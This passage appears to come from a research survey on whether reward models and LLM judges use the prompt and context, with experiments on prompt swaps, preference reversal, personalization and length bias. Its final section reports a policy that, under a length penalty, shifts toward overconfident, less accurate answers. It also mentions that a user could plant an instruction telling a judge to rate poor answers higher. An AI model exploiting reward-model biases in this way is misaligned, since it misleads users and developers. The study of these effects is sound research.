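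The researchers sampled 32 solutions to each problem and measured how much each score changed when they removed part of the input. For the smallest Skywork model, deleting the question generally changed scores less than deleting half of the solution's steps. Deleting every step and leaving only the final answer changed them most.

They also ran best-of-N sampling with the damaged inputs. The table gives the percentage of problems solved, averaged over four benchmarks. "No selection" is the language model's accuracy without a reward model.

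| Reward model | N | No selection | Full input | Question deleted | First half of steps deleted | Second half of steps deleted | Wrong question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork, 1.5 billion parameters | 16 | 64.4 | 66.5 | 66.1 | 65.5 | 64.6 | 65.4 |
| Llama, scores whole solutions | 8 | 24.8 | 35.2 | 32.2 | 32.2 | 32.6 | 24.0 |
| Llama, scores each step | 8 | 24.8 | 33.0 | 31.1 | 30.8 | 29.7 | 23.2 |

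Without the question, the three models kept between 71% and 81% of the improvement they produced with the full input. The larger Skywork model lost only 0.2 points. But the Llama model that scores whole solutions lost 3.0 points, about as much as it lost when half of the steps were deleted, so the question is not always the least important part of the input.

When the question was replaced with one from another problem (the wrong-question column), both Llama models did slightly worse than no selection, and the larger Skywork model lost almost 3 points. A model that ignored the question would have chosen the same solutions as before. These results are hard to square with Xu and colleagues' unqualified conclusion that reward models mainly check whether a solution is consistent and complete, and depend little on understanding the problem.

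A simpler explanation for why deleting the question does so little damage is that a worked solution usually repeats the problem's numbers and makes clear what it is solving for, so a reader could often reconstruct the question. The collapse under a wrong question isn't a fault either, because all N candidates solve a different problem and the model has no correct one to pick. Scores also moved a lot in another of their tests, which changed the numbers in the question, as they should when the solution no longer fits the problem.

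### What a wrong prompt costs one answer

Modrzejewski and Radzikowski tested a broader set of prompt substitutions on general chat answers, mainly using six open reward models with seven to eight billion parameters. They rescored each answer under a fixed instruction such as "Please respond.", four random prompts, the four prompts with the most similar wording, and new prompts that asked for something related.

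On HelpSteer2, a dataset of answers with human ratings, the scores of six reward models depended strongly on what the prompt asked for and only weakly on how it was worded. Replacing the original prompt with a random one lowered the average score by 1.09 standard deviations for the Tulu-3 reward model and by 3.16 to 3.65 for the other five. Replacing it with a prompt for a related task lowered the average by 1.08 for Tulu-3 and by 1.77 to 2.55 for the others. The original prompt gave a higher score than all four random prompts for 88% of answers with Tulu-3 and for 94% to 99% with the others, compared with 20% expected by chance. Rewording the prompt accounted for only 1% to 5% of the variation in scores.

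In multi-turn conversations, removing every message before the last user message also changed the final answer's score by an average of 0.57 to 1.08 standard deviations, depending on the model.

The penalty was smaller when the new prompt was close to the original. When it asked only part of the original question, the average loss was 0.70 to 1.29 standard deviations, and 21% to 31% of answers scored no lower than before. A smaller penalty is partly justified, since an answer to the whole question usually contains an answer to the part. But the answer may also contain a lot that the narrower question didn't ask for, like the four paragraphs on the Cold War.

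These figures compare one answer's scores under different prompts, so they include the offset c(x), which pairwise training leaves undetermined. When the prompts are drawn at random from the same collection, the offsets should roughly average out. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski checked this by replacing every answer with the same polite stock reply. The reply then scored higher under the original prompt than under the random ones no more often than chance. With related tasks, however, two models scored the stock reply higher under the original prompt more often than chance, so part of their penalty for related tasks must come from the prompts themselves.

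Pairwise training can teach a reward model to score an answer lower when it is paired with the wrong prompt, even though the training never compares an answer's scores under two prompts. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model with the Bradley-Terry loss on 6,667 HelpSteer2 pairs, and pairing answers with a random prompt lowered their scores by about 2.0 standard deviations. When the same model was trained to predict the ratings instead, the drop was about 2.8 standard deviations.

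They also compared the models' scores with human ratings from HelpSteer, an earlier dataset with four rated answers to each prompt. When the models saw the real prompts, the correlation between a prompt's average score and its average human rating was 0.40 to 0.58, depending on the model. When they saw a generic instruction instead, it fell to between −0.03 and 0.15. The models evidently need the prompt to tell which requests received good answers. But this correlation compares averages across prompts, so it can't show whether the prompt affects the choice between two answers to the same request.

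### Do reward models use the prompt only to check relevance?

The swap test on QRM-Llama3-8B and the mismatch penalties could both be right if a wrong prompt lowers every answer's score by the same amount. That amount cancels in a comparison, as the offset c(x) does, so the gap between two answers stays the same. Such a reward model would detect whether an answer fits the prompt, but the prompt would have little effect on which of two fitting answers it prefers. For a question about the Berlin Wall, it would reject tyre instructions but still prefer a four-paragraph answer to "1989".

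If this explanation were complete, the models' preferences between answers to the same prompt should agree with human ratings about as well under a wrong prompt as under the right one. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski's appendix has data to test this. Among answers to the same prompt, they measured the slope of a model's score against the human rating, which is how many standard deviations the score rises when the rating rises by one. A slope of zero means the score no longer follows the ratings, and a negative slope means the score tends to be higher for the worse answer. The table shows their results on HelpSteer.

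| Reward model | Own prompt | Generic instruction | Random prompts | Prompts with similar wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-V2 (Qwen3) | 0.39 | −0.02 | −0.15 | −0.11 |
| Skywork (Llama 3.1) | 0.34 | −0.13 | −0.22 | −0.17 |
| Tulu-3 | 0.34 | 0.15 | 0.13 | 0.12 |
| ArmoRM | 0.54 | 0.17 | 0.19 | 0.22 |
| URM | 0.41 | −0.19 | −0.17 | −0.09 |
| DPA | 0.54 | 0.21 | 0.26 | 0.27 |

With the wrong prompt, all six models lost at least half of their slope, and three gave worse answers higher scores. This counts against the idea that a wrong prompt lowers every answer's score by the same amount. The slopes may have turned negative because a good answer is often specific to its request and so fits a different one especially badly, while a vague or evasive reply fits almost any request equally well.

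Tulu-3 comes closest to what the equal-penalty account predicts. On HelpSteer2, random prompts lowered its slope only from 0.30 to 0.23, while they lowered the Llama-based Skywork model's slope from 0.46 to 0.06. Tulu-3 also had by far the smallest mismatch penalty, so it seems to depend less on the prompt in general.

These results are hard to reconcile with the swap test on QRM-Llama3-8B. If the gap for every pair stayed near its original value, the slope could not change sign. The two studies tested different reward models on different answers. QRM-Llama3-8B had also been trained on the pairs in its test, which may explain why its gaps moved so little. Its result probably shouldn't be taken as typical of reward models.

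A weaker version of the relevance account still fits the evidence. Relevance comes in degrees, and one answer may cover a whole request while another misses half. A model that used the prompt only to measure relevance would rank those two correctly, and would lose that ability when someone replaced the prompt. It could still use a context-free preference for length to choose between two fully relevant answers. The slopes can't rule this out, because the ratings combine relevance with everything else annotators cared about.

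### When neither answer fits the new prompt

The main weakness of swap tests is that they often have no correct result to compare with. Suppose the prompt asks when the Berlin Wall fell, and the two responses are twelve steps on fixing a tyre and two sentences on the same repair. One could argue that their scores should be equal, since both are useless. One could also prefer the short response because it wastes less time, or the long one because it is better written. Annotators hardly ever judge such pairs, so a reward model that keeps the same score gap as under the original prompt hasn't violated any preference that people expressed.

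A reward model's strange preference between two irrelevant answers may not do much harm, because in best-of-N sampling and reinforcement learning it scores answers that a language model wrote for the prompt. A language model will rarely respond to a question about history with two sets of tyre instructions, so a preference between them would seldom affect what a user sees.

The problem also weakens the evidence that reward models use the prompt to judge quality. When a slope falls to zero under random prompts, the model may have been using the prompt this way, or it may give erratic scores to inputs unlike anything in its training data. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski acknowledge that their generic instruction may fall outside the models' usual range of inputs. Prompts with similar wording look more natural, but both answers may still fail to address them.

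A prompt swap has a correct result when both answers still address the new prompt and people agree on which answer is better for it. Replacing "Teach me about the fall of the Berlin Wall" with "What year did the Berlin Wall fall?" meets this standard, because both answers contain the year and the preference should reverse. Adding an instruction to the prompt, such as a request for brevity, can also meet it without changing the topic.

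## Do reward models reverse a preference when a stated context calls for it?

Reward models often reverse a preference when the context states a short criterion that only one of the two answers meets. They reverse it less reliably when the context describes a situation or a user. Some models keep most of their ordinary preferences even when instructed to favour bad answers.

Testing whether a reward model reverses a preference requires two answers that both suit the prompt, and contexts that clearly favour one or the other. Swapping in an unrelated prompt rarely meets these conditions, so Pitis and colleagues built the Reasonable Preference Reversal dataset for this test.

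### The same answers in two contexts

Each item in the dataset has one prompt, two answers and two contexts, and the better answer in one context is the worse answer in the other. In the earlier pineapple pizza example, one essay mentions vitamin C, manganese and fibre, and traces the topping to Canada in the 1960s. The other discusses sales, market reach and supply chains. The first essay should win if the criterion is to include nutritional facts and historical data, and the second should win if the criterion is to consider the economic impact on the food industry.

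The dataset also has a version that replaces each criterion with a scenario, in this case the nutrition class and the business competition. The scenario may not mention the criterion, so a reader may have to work out what the student needs.

As in the earlier length example, a context can change the gap between two answers' scores without changing which one scores higher. A model that generally scores the nutrition essay much higher might still score it higher for the business competition, but by a smaller margin.

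A model that ignores the context is right in one context and wrong in the other, so its accuracy is 50%. If one context from each pair is chosen at random for testing, the share of pairs that a model gets right in both contexts is at least (2 × accuracy) − 100%. An accuracy of 75% could therefore mean that the model reverses correctly on half of the pairs and never reverses on the rest.

GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model from 2023, wrote the criteria, scenarios and answers. Pitis and colleagues started with about 42,000 prompts that had no explicitly correct answer. They had GPT-4 Turbo propose two criteria and two answers for each prompt, then reject any proposal in which a preference was unclear or an answer was poor, which left about 32,000 items. Writing and checking the scenarios reduced these to about 11,000, of which 1,000 serve as the test set.

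The instructions to GPT-4 Turbo ruled out criteria that were direct opposites and superficial ones such as the level of detail. The dataset therefore leaves out reversals like the one between the tutorial and the quick fact, where length is good in one context and bad in the other. The two pizza essays, by contrast, differ in content, and each context favours the content of a different essay.

### Results for models without reversal training

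The table shows the percentage of cases in which models from 2024 or earlier chose the right answer. None was trained on the reversal dataset. UltraRM (13 billion parameters) and Mistral RM (7 billion) are trained reward models, and the others are general language models that scored each answer as LLM judges.

| Model | Stated criterion | Scenario | System prompt | User profile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
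| UltraRM | 87.6 | 77.3 | 65.5 | 74.6 |
| Mistral RM | 86.7 | 74.9 | 67.9 | 70.7 |
| Llama 3 8B | 67.9 | 63.4 | 56.6 | 57.9 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 85.0 | 74.5 | 61.6 | 75.9 |
| Llama 3 70B | 72.6 | 66.9 | 56.4 | 63.2 |
| Llama 3 70B Instruct | 92.5 | 81.1 | 68.7 | 79.6 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 90.1 | 74.8 | 64.0 | 73.8 |
| People (100 items) | 97 | 95 | – | – |

Without any context, every model scored between 49% and 53% on the reversal dataset, as expected from the dataset's design. With a stated criterion, UltraRM must have been right in both contexts on at least about 75% of the pairs. That is a strong result for a reward model that was never trained to take a separate criterion, and it is evidence against the idea that such models apply only context-free rules.

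Every model did worse with scenarios than with criteria, while people scored only two points lower. For GPT-4 Turbo, the minimum possible share of correct reversals fell from about 80% with a criterion to about 50% with a scenario. The pairs and answers are the same in both versions, so the models mostly had trouble working out what a situation calls for.

Instruction training mattered more than model size. The 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 Instruct did better than the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 without instruction training, probably because judging an answer by a stated criterion resembles following an instruction.

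The system prompts in the table come from Multifaceted Bench, another synthetic dataset. Pitis and colleagues paired answers to the same user prompt written for different system prompts. For the user profiles, they had GPT-4 Turbo label the reversal test set from the point of view of five invented users. These labels are noisy, since GPT-4 Turbo's later scores for individual answers matched them only 74% of the time. The profile column also has no fixed 50% baseline, because a user's preferences may happen to match the model's.

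### Asking for nonsense or bad answers

A stated criterion usually adds a reason to prefer one of the answers. In a harder test, Pitis and colleagues added instructions that conflict with a general preference for good answers. The nonsense instruction begins "We are playing a game of nonsense" and says ratings should be random and unrelated to the answer. The bad-answer instruction says the user wants examples of how an assistant should not respond, and ends with "You should give poor responses higher ratings."

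They applied both to 1,000 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a website where people choose between answers from two language models. The table shows the percentage of comparisons in which each model agreed with the human choice. The last column shows the percentage a model would have if it reversed all its ordinary preferences.

| Model | No added context | Nonsense | Bad answers wanted | Every preference reversed |
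|---|---|---|---|---|
| UltraRM | 77.1 | 71.8 | 71.9 | 22.9 |
| Mistral RM | 77.6 | 66.7 | 64.8 | 22.4 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 72.7 | 54.3 | 69.8 | 27.3 |
| Llama 3 70B Instruct | 77.8 | 45.2 | 35.2 | 22.2 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 72.0 | 49.8 | 39.3 | 28.0 |

Ideally, agreement with the human choices would be 50% under the nonsense instruction and close to zero under the bad-answer instruction. The last column gives a more realistic target than zero, because the models only partly agree with the human choices to begin with. UltraRM still falls far short of that target. Its agreement dropped by only 5 points, about as much as if it had reversed a random tenth of its preferences. Llama 3 70B Instruct's agreement dropped about as much as if it had reversed a random three quarters of its own.

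The nonsense results are harder to interpret, because the judge is told both that the answer should be nonsensical and that the rating should be random. Random rating would put agreement near 50%, and favouring the worse answer because it is closer to nonsense would put it below 50%, so only results well above 50% are clear failures. Llama 3 70B Instruct may have favoured the worse answers on Preference Bench, a synthetic dataset, where its agreement fell to 29%.

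UltraRM responded more on Preference Bench, where the bad-answer instruction cut its agreement with the human choice from 89% to 47%. So the instruction does change the score gap, but often by too little to outweigh a general preference for good answers. People rarely ask for bad answers, so that preference is almost always useful and training does little to teach a reward model the exception. Fine-tuning on reversal pairs helped, but the model still agreed with the human choice 52% of the time when the instruction called for bad answers.

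A teacher who wants wrong options for a multiple-choice test has a legitimate reason to ask for bad answers, and UltraRM would probably handle that request poorly too. One could still argue that a reward model like UltraRM should resist such instructions, because it has no separate input for a developer's instructions and a malicious user could include the same sentence in a prompt.

### Long user profiles

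A user profile adds another difficulty because most of its content is irrelevant to the request. Ghate, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested this in *EVALUESTEER* with profiles based on the World Values Survey, an international survey of people's beliefs. They created 288 users by combining 18 sets of values with 16 sets of style preferences, which cover length, reading difficulty, confidence and warmth.

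GPT-4o wrote answers to 24 prompts, such as a question about whether family is important. In some pairs, the answers took different positions, and in others they differed only in style. Four LLM judges, including GPT-4.1-Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and two trained Skywork reward models chose between the answers. The correct choice was the answer that suited the user. Crossing the users, prompts, styles and types of pair gave 165,888 comparisons.

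The full profile contained about 200 statements about values and four about style. With the whole profile in the input, the best model was right just under 75% of the time, up from 42% with no information about the user. When the input contained only the relevant preferences, accuracy was above 99%.

This 25-point gap is partly a product of how Ghate and colleagues chose the data. They kept a conversation only if GPT-4.1 always chose correctly when shown just the relevant preferences, which guaranteed that model near-perfect accuracy in that condition. Still, adding irrelevant statements to the profile didn't change the correct answers, so the drop in accuracy suggests that the models had trouble finding the relevant statements.

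Another test put a user's values and style preferences in conflict. One answer matched the user's values but was written in a style the user disliked, while the other had the right style but fitted the user's values less well. The models weren't told which mattered more. All six favoured style, by an average of 33 percentage points. The user's profile had 200 value statements and only four style statements, but this imbalance doesn't explain the result, because the models still favoured style when the profile had four of each.

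Ma, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Personalized RewardBench*, also found that reward models generally do better with a summary of what a user wants than with the user's history. Their 2,830 pairs each contain one answer that meets a particular user's criteria and one that avoids them. Gemini 3 Flash, the best judge they tested, chose the right answer for 72% to 76% of pairs without any information about the user. Adding users' earlier questions to the input generally lowered the reward models' accuracy. Replacing this history with criteria that another model inferred from it reversed the loss. When Gemini 3 Flash received both the history and the true criteria, its accuracy rose to 98% to 99%.

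These figures aren't directly comparable with those for reversal pairs. A judge can reach 76% here without using any context, because many personal criteria overlap with general ideas of a good answer. Gemini 3 Flash also wrote the answers from the same criteria it later used to judge them, which probably made the task easier. But on this benchmark, as in *EVALUESTEER*, models follow a short, relevant criterion much better than the raw information from which someone could infer it.

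### Reversing a user's past choices

A user's past choices can also serve as context. A personalized reward model might receive four earlier pairs, with labels showing which answer the user chose, and score two new answers for that user. If someone swaps the labels, the same four pairs describe a user with different tastes.

In *Using Context Is Not Enough*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) used such swaps to test reward models based on Qwen2.5 (0.5 billion parameters) and Llama 3.2 (1 billion). They trained and tested the models on three datasets of simulated users. In the simplest, one user always prefers the more helpful answer and the other always prefers the more honest one. They counted a swap only if every simulated user consistent with the new labels would prefer the opposite answer to the new prompt, so reversing the preference was always correct.

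Among predictions that were correct before the swap, an average of only 14% reversed. Telling the Qwen model to pay attention to the labels didn't reliably help. Reversals rose from 7% to 9% on the dataset with two types of user, but fell from 21% to 8% on one with four types.

However, the models had barely learned the task, with accuracy between 51% and 60% on new pairs. A model that ignores the labels will often be right by luck and won't change its prediction after a swap, so the low reversal rate is largely the same finding as the low accuracy. On the dataset with two types of user, example choices raised the Qwen model's training accuracy from 48% to 97%, but its accuracy on new pairs was only 53%. The model had probably memorized which combinations of example texts went with which outcome, without learning what the labels meant.

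The labels did contain usable information. Wang and colleagues developed another method that stores past choices in some of the model's weights instead of its input. Each past choice changes a weight matrix W by

ΔW = η · v · (k⁺ − k⁻)ᵀ

Here k⁺ and k⁻ are the model's internal representations of the chosen and rejected answers, v is a direction linked to high reward, and η sets the size of the step. Swapping the labels reverses the sign of ΔW. Wang and colleagues prove that, in a simplified model with one such layer, the swap shifts the reward gap for a new pair by the same amount in the opposite direction. As with the pizza essays, the preference reverses only if the shift is larger than the gap the model started with.

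With this method, 78% of predictions reversed after a swap, and the Qwen model's accuracy on the dataset with two types of user rose from 53% to 75%. So the failure came from how these small models processed the examples as text. Much larger models may not have this problem, since they are generally better at learning from examples in their input.

### Newer tests of LLM judges

LLM judges receive written criteria, often called a rubric, so researchers can reverse them. Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues (2026) did this in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* using HealthBench, a set of medical conversations for which clinicians wrote the criteria. The judge, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, decided whether an answer met one criterion. When another model rewrote the criterion to mean the opposite, the judge's decision changed for only 17% of answers from Gemma and 32% of answers from Llama.

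Even a perfect judge might not always change its decision when the criterion is reversed. If the original criterion is "recommends drug A" and the reversed one is "recommends against drug A", an answer that doesn't mention the drug fails both. When Bagaria and colleagues kept the criterion and replaced an answer meant to satisfy it with one meant to violate it, the small judge changed its decision in only 38% of cases. It seems to have been unreliable in general, so its results on reversed criteria are weak evidence about the effect of context in particular.

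Stronger judges are better at following a simple reversal. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?*, reversed the number scale in the rubric, so that 1 meant excellent and 5 meant poor, and then converted the scores back. On a set of news summaries, GPT-5.4 repeated its exact score 86% of the time when the scale stayed the same and 82% of the time when it was reversed. For Gemma 4 31B, agreement fell from 98% to 81%.

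Across seven judges and five benchmarks, reversing the scale caused a drop of 0 to 33 points, and the drop exceeded 2 points in 30 of the 35 combinations. A judge that ignored the reversal on a five-point scale would agree with itself only when it gave a 3, so these judges mostly followed the new scale. But the same answers still counted as good, and the judges only had to change how they reported a judgement, so this test is much easier than one that reverses the preference itself.

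Judges can also prefer one answer when the context supports neither. *When Rubrics Do Not Decide* (2026) tested six open-weight judges on pairs of answers, using five yes-or-no criteria. Under the stated rule, one answer wins only if it does at least as well on every criterion and better on at least one. The judges got all the clear wins and ties right. But when each answer was better on a different criterion, so that neither should win, they picked a winner in 9% to 81% of cases, depending on the judge. They often favoured the answer that met more criteria, although the rule doesn't allow this. The judges answered without step-by-step reasoning, so reasoning models might do better.

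### Are synthetic reversals too easy?

Real contexts are less clear-cut than those in the reversal dataset. Pitis and colleagues acknowledge that filtering out ambiguous items made the remaining ones rather easy to judge. In the pizza essays, for example, the criterion for the business context includes the phrase "economic impact", and the matching answer contains the word "economic" twice. A reward model could choose correctly by matching words, without understanding what the student needs.

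Ma and colleagues found that the chosen answers in their benchmark shared 1.6 to 1.8 times as many words with the user's criteria as the rejected ones did. They reasonably take this overlap as a sign that the answers differ in how well they meet the criteria, but it also means that a judge that sees the criteria would do well by matching words. Scenarios offer fewer matching words, which may partly explain why every model did worse on them.

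Models also do worse when the answers are less closely matched to the contexts. On Multifaceted Bench, whose answers were not written to produce reversals, no model without reversal training scored above 69%. In *RewardAnything*, Yu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) had ten language models try to follow the same stated principle, so the answers differed mainly in how well they followed it. Three trained reward models ranked 63% to 71% of pairs correctly, and GPT-4.1 ranked 82.5%. GPT-4.1's score may have been helped by its being one of the four models that produced the rankings used for scoring, although two people checked each ranking.

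Ghate and colleagues argue that a controlled test gives an upper bound on what a model can do, because real use adds complications. This is good reason to distrust the 88% to 93% that the better models reached with stated criteria. It also makes the drop from criteria to scenarios more worrying, since real users are more likely to describe a situation than to state a criterion. But the argument doesn't apply to every synthetic test, because some use inputs that are rare in practice, such as prompts that ask for bad answers or include 200 statements about the user's values. Models may fail these tests because the input is unfamiliar, and do better in ordinary use.

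Evidence from real preferences is limited. Pitis and colleagues had GPT-4 guess a context for each Chatbot Arena comparison from the prompt and the two answers. Giving UltraRM this guess raised its agreement with the human choice only from 77.1% to 78.7%. When GPT-4 could also see which answer the person had chosen, agreement rose to 85.8%, but a context written with that knowledge may describe the winning answer rather than the person's actual reason for choosing it.

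Human labels don't necessarily solve the problem either. PrincipleBench, a set of 487 examples from *RLBFF* (2025), records whether answers meet principles such as clarity, but keeps only labels on which three annotators agreed. This removes mistakes, but also many of the borderline cases that make real preferences difficult. A more realistic reversal test would need people to compare the same two answers in two contexts taken from actual use, and would keep the cases where they disagree.

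## Do preferences for length and formatting carry over to prompts where they are wrong?

Researchers have repeatedly found that reward models favour long, heavily formatted or confident answers. This general bias alone does not show spurious transfer, because people may prefer longer answers to most prompts, and a model that accurately predicts their preferences would then favour long answers too.

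### What would count as evidence

If a reward model has learned exactly the right rule for the earlier mixture of 80% tutorials and 20% quick facts, it scores the longer answer higher in 80% of pairs. A plot of its scores against word counts would show a clear preference for length, even though the model scores the longer answer higher exactly when people prefer it.

To show spurious transfer, a study must find that people favour a feature under some prompts but not others, and that the reward model favours it under both. Strictly, these should be the people whose judgements trained the model. The two answers being compared should otherwise be as similar as possible, because longer answers often contain more information and formatted ones are often more carefully written.

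None of the studies below meets every part of this standard, though a few come close. Studies that correlate scores with length over a whole dataset are the least informative. Sorting the pairs by whether people chose the longer answer helps. Experiments that rewrite an answer to change a single feature reveal the most about the reward model, but usually little about what people want.

### Length and score over a whole dataset

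*A Long Way to Go* (Singhal et al., 2023) found that reward models tend to score longer answers higher whether or not they are more helpful. In a typical example from *Loose lips sink ships* (2023), a reward model trained on HH-RLHF scored 4,000 answers from a language model, and the scores rose strongly with length. However, a plot of scores against lengths can't show how much of the extra reward the longer answers deserved. If the answers respond to different prompts, the scores also include the offset c(x).

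In mathematics, reward models seem to favor shorter solutions instead. Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF*, trained reward models on pairs of solutions to grade-school and competition problems. They then grouped the preferred solutions from the test set by length and averaged the scores in each group. An ordinary Bradley-Terry reward model and two more elaborate ones gave markedly lower scores to longer solutions.

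This is evidence against a universal rule that longer is better, but it doesn't show that the models penalize length itself. Harder problems need longer solutions, and a reward model may score solutions to hard problems lower because those solutions are more likely to contain a mistake. The offset c(x) could also differ between hard and easy problems. To separate length from difficulty, one has to compare long and short solutions to the same problem.

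Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested five reward models for length bias. For each problem in GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics questions, they had a language model write an incorrect answer, averaging 184 words, and a correct one, averaging 171. The same language model then padded the correct answer to an average of 477 words. A reward model with no length bias would choose the correct answer over the incorrect one equally often whether or not the correct answer was padded.

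All five models showed a significant difference between the two versions. An older model based on DeBERTa did no better than chance when the answers had ordinary lengths, but it usually chose the correct answer once that answer was padded. Several newer models instead chose the incorrect answer more often when the correct one was long. Their developers had curated the training data to remove a preference for verbosity, and Fein and colleagues think this overcorrected.

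The newer models may therefore show spurious transfer of a preference for short answers. Preferring the shorter of two correct answers is reasonable, but hardly anyone would prefer a short wrong answer to a long correct one. However, the experiment covers only mathematics, so it doesn't show that the models learned this preference from other kinds of prompt. The padding may also have made the correct answers worse in ways besides length, but they would have to be very bad to justify choosing a wrong answer.

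### Pairs where people chose the longer answer

Bu, Huo and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Excess and Deficiency*, start from the idea that the right length depends on the question. They argue that people typically want detail when they ask for an explanation suited to a five-year-old, but a direct answer when they ask what makes garlic spicy. If so, a correction that removes the effect of length everywhere should do harm where people want a long answer.

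Bu and colleagues trained reward models on WebGPT, a dataset of about 20,000 human comparisons of answers to open-ended questions. They tested an ordinary reward model, two general corrections for length, and their own method. The first correction balances the training data so that the longer answer wins as often as the shorter one. The second, ODIN, learns separate scores for length and quality and then discards the length score. Their own method keeps the length score but multiplies it by a weight that the model computes from the prompt. The table shows how often each model chose the wrong answer, in percent.

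| Reward model | Errors when people chose the longer answer | Errors when people chose the shorter answer | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 19.5 | 64.2 | 62.2 |
| Balanced data | 44.3 | 37.2 | 59.1 |
| ODIN | 45.1 | 39.1 | 57.9 |
| Weight computed from the prompt | 30.5 | 46.6 | 63.2 |

Both general corrections lowered overall accuracy and more than doubled the errors on pairs where people had chosen the longer answer. Length evidently helped predict which answer people preferred.

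Bu and colleagues call the two groups "length-sensitive" and "length-neutral", but they sorted the pairs by which answer won, not by what the prompt asked for. A person may choose the longer answer to a quick question because the shorter one is wrong. The difference between the ordinary model's error rates is also weaker evidence than it looks, because even a reward model with exactly the right rule can have very different error rates. In the running example, where annotators sometimes go against their usual choice, such a model would be wrong on 3% of the pairs in which they chose the longer answer and 31% of the pairs in which they chose the shorter one.

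The weight computed from the prompt is a more direct test. If people's preference for length depends on the prompt, and a model can learn how, this method should predict their choices better than an ordinary reward model. It was right 1.0 point more often on WebGPT and 1.7 points more often on a subset of HH-RLHF, but 1.7 points less often on technical questions from Stack Exchange. With two other base models, its accuracy fell by 1.2 and 0.3 points. It beat both general corrections in all five comparisons, which is good evidence against ignoring length altogether, but its advantage over an ordinary reward model is much less certain.

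### When a general correction helps

Applying the same correction to every prompt can still fix spurious transfer, depending on what the reward model has learned. The table below shows three models from the running example after subtracting each model's average length weight over the 80/20 mixture of prompts. The mixed model is the one from the first section.

| Reward model | Length weight before: tutorials | Before: quick facts | After: tutorials | After: quick facts |
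|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct rule | 2.20 | −2.20 | 0.88 | −3.52 |
| Mixed | 2.50 | 0.50 | 0.40 | −1.60 |
| Context-free | 1.05 | 1.05 | 0 | 0 |

The mixed model wrongly scores long answers to quick questions above short ones until the correction reverses the ranking. It already had a conditional preference for short answers to these questions, but a larger context-free preference for long answers outweighed it. The context-free model has no conditional preference, so the correction only removes the effect of length on its scores. The correct model still ranks lengths correctly, but its preference is now too weak in one case and too strong in the other.

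Results from real reward models also vary. In *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention*, Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida (2026) subtracted one point from the reward for every 1,000 characters in an answer. This lowered the accuracy of one reward model, FsfairX, from 95.1% to 93.5% on RewardBench pairs where the longer answer was better, but raised it from 77.9% to 85.1% on pairs where the shorter answer was better. Overall accuracy rose by 3 percentage points. A second model, GRM, was already about equally accurate on both groups and hardly improved.

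They also tested a stronger correction, which estimates how the reward varies with length and subtracts the length-dependent part. The next table gives percent accuracy on RM-Bench, which varies the style of right and wrong answers.

| Reward model | Correction | Right answer more elaborate | Same style | Right answer plainer | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FsfairX | None | 88.4 | 75.7 | 49.8 | 71.3 |
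| FsfairX | Fixed penalty | 82.4 | 77.1 | 59.6 | 73.0 |
| FsfairX | Estimated effect removed | 59.6 | 74.1 | 80.1 | 71.3 |
| GRM | None | 86.7 | 71.5 | 45.7 | 68.0 |
| GRM | Fixed penalty | 84.0 | 71.6 | 51.3 | 68.9 |
| GRM | Estimated effect removed | 69.5 | 70.2 | 67.0 | 68.9 |

Removing the estimated effect left GRM with almost no preference between styles. FsfairX switched from preferring elaborate answers to preferring plain ones about half as strongly, and overall accuracy stayed the same. On a benchmark containing only pairs in which the right answer is plainer, the score would have risen by 30 points.

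Shinoda and colleagues' own method holds fewer than 2% of a reward model's neurons at their median activity. It mostly avoids this trade-off, but it raised FsfairX's accuracy by only 0.1 points on RewardBench pairs where the shorter answer is better.

### What happens to the other preferences

Even a correction that removes exactly the right amount of length preference may introduce other problems. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) argue in *Reward Bias Substitution* that suppressing one bias can redirect optimization pressure to another feature that correlates with it. Training still reinforces answers that score well, so if extra length no longer earns reward, the policy may become more confident or more flattering.

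A small example shows how. Suppose the reward model adds 1 point for each standard deviation of length and 0.5 points for each standard deviation of confidence. Suppose also that the two features follow a normal distribution in the reference model's answers, with correlation ρ. With β = 1, the ideal policy from the first section then shifts the average of each feature by

length: 1 + 0.5ρ  confidence: 0.5 + ρ

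Let ρ be −0.5, so that longer answers tend to be less confident. Training then raises average length by 0.75 standard deviations and leaves confidence unchanged, because the reward for length lowers confidence as much as the reward for confidence raises it. If a developer removes the length term, the policy's answers become 0.25 standard deviations shorter and 0.5 standard deviations more confident than the reference model's. The increase in confidence comes from a preference the reward model already had.

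If ρ is 0 instead, confidence rises by 0.5 with or without the correction. The reward model and the correction are the same for both values of ρ, and only the reference model differs. Lamparth and colleagues prove a general version of this result. For a fixed test set, reward model and correction, they construct four reference models. Depending on which one the developer trains, the correction succeeds cleanly, succeeds with a side effect, shifts the problem to another feature, or removes something useful. No score computed on the test set can distinguish these outcomes, even if the true quality of every answer is known, but the developer can distinguish them by measuring several features in the trained policy's own answers.

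The effect also appeared in training. The policy was Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, and its reward was the score from a strong Skywork reward model minus a penalty of 0, 4 or 8 points per 100 tokens. As the penalty rose from 0 to 8, the average answer shrank from 204 to 170 tokens. The policy's average stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84, while its accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of open-ended factual questions, fell from 56% to 41%. Its confidence also became a worse guide to whether an answer was right. Multiple-choice accuracy and the measured rate of sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user, didn't change.

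Training without the penalty left confidence and accuracy at their original levels, so the penalty caused the change, but it is less clear how. The reward model may have favoured confident answers, as Lamparth and colleagues suggest, or the policy may have dropped hedges and useful reasoning because they make answers longer. Training with the penalty but without the reward model would help distinguish these explanations.

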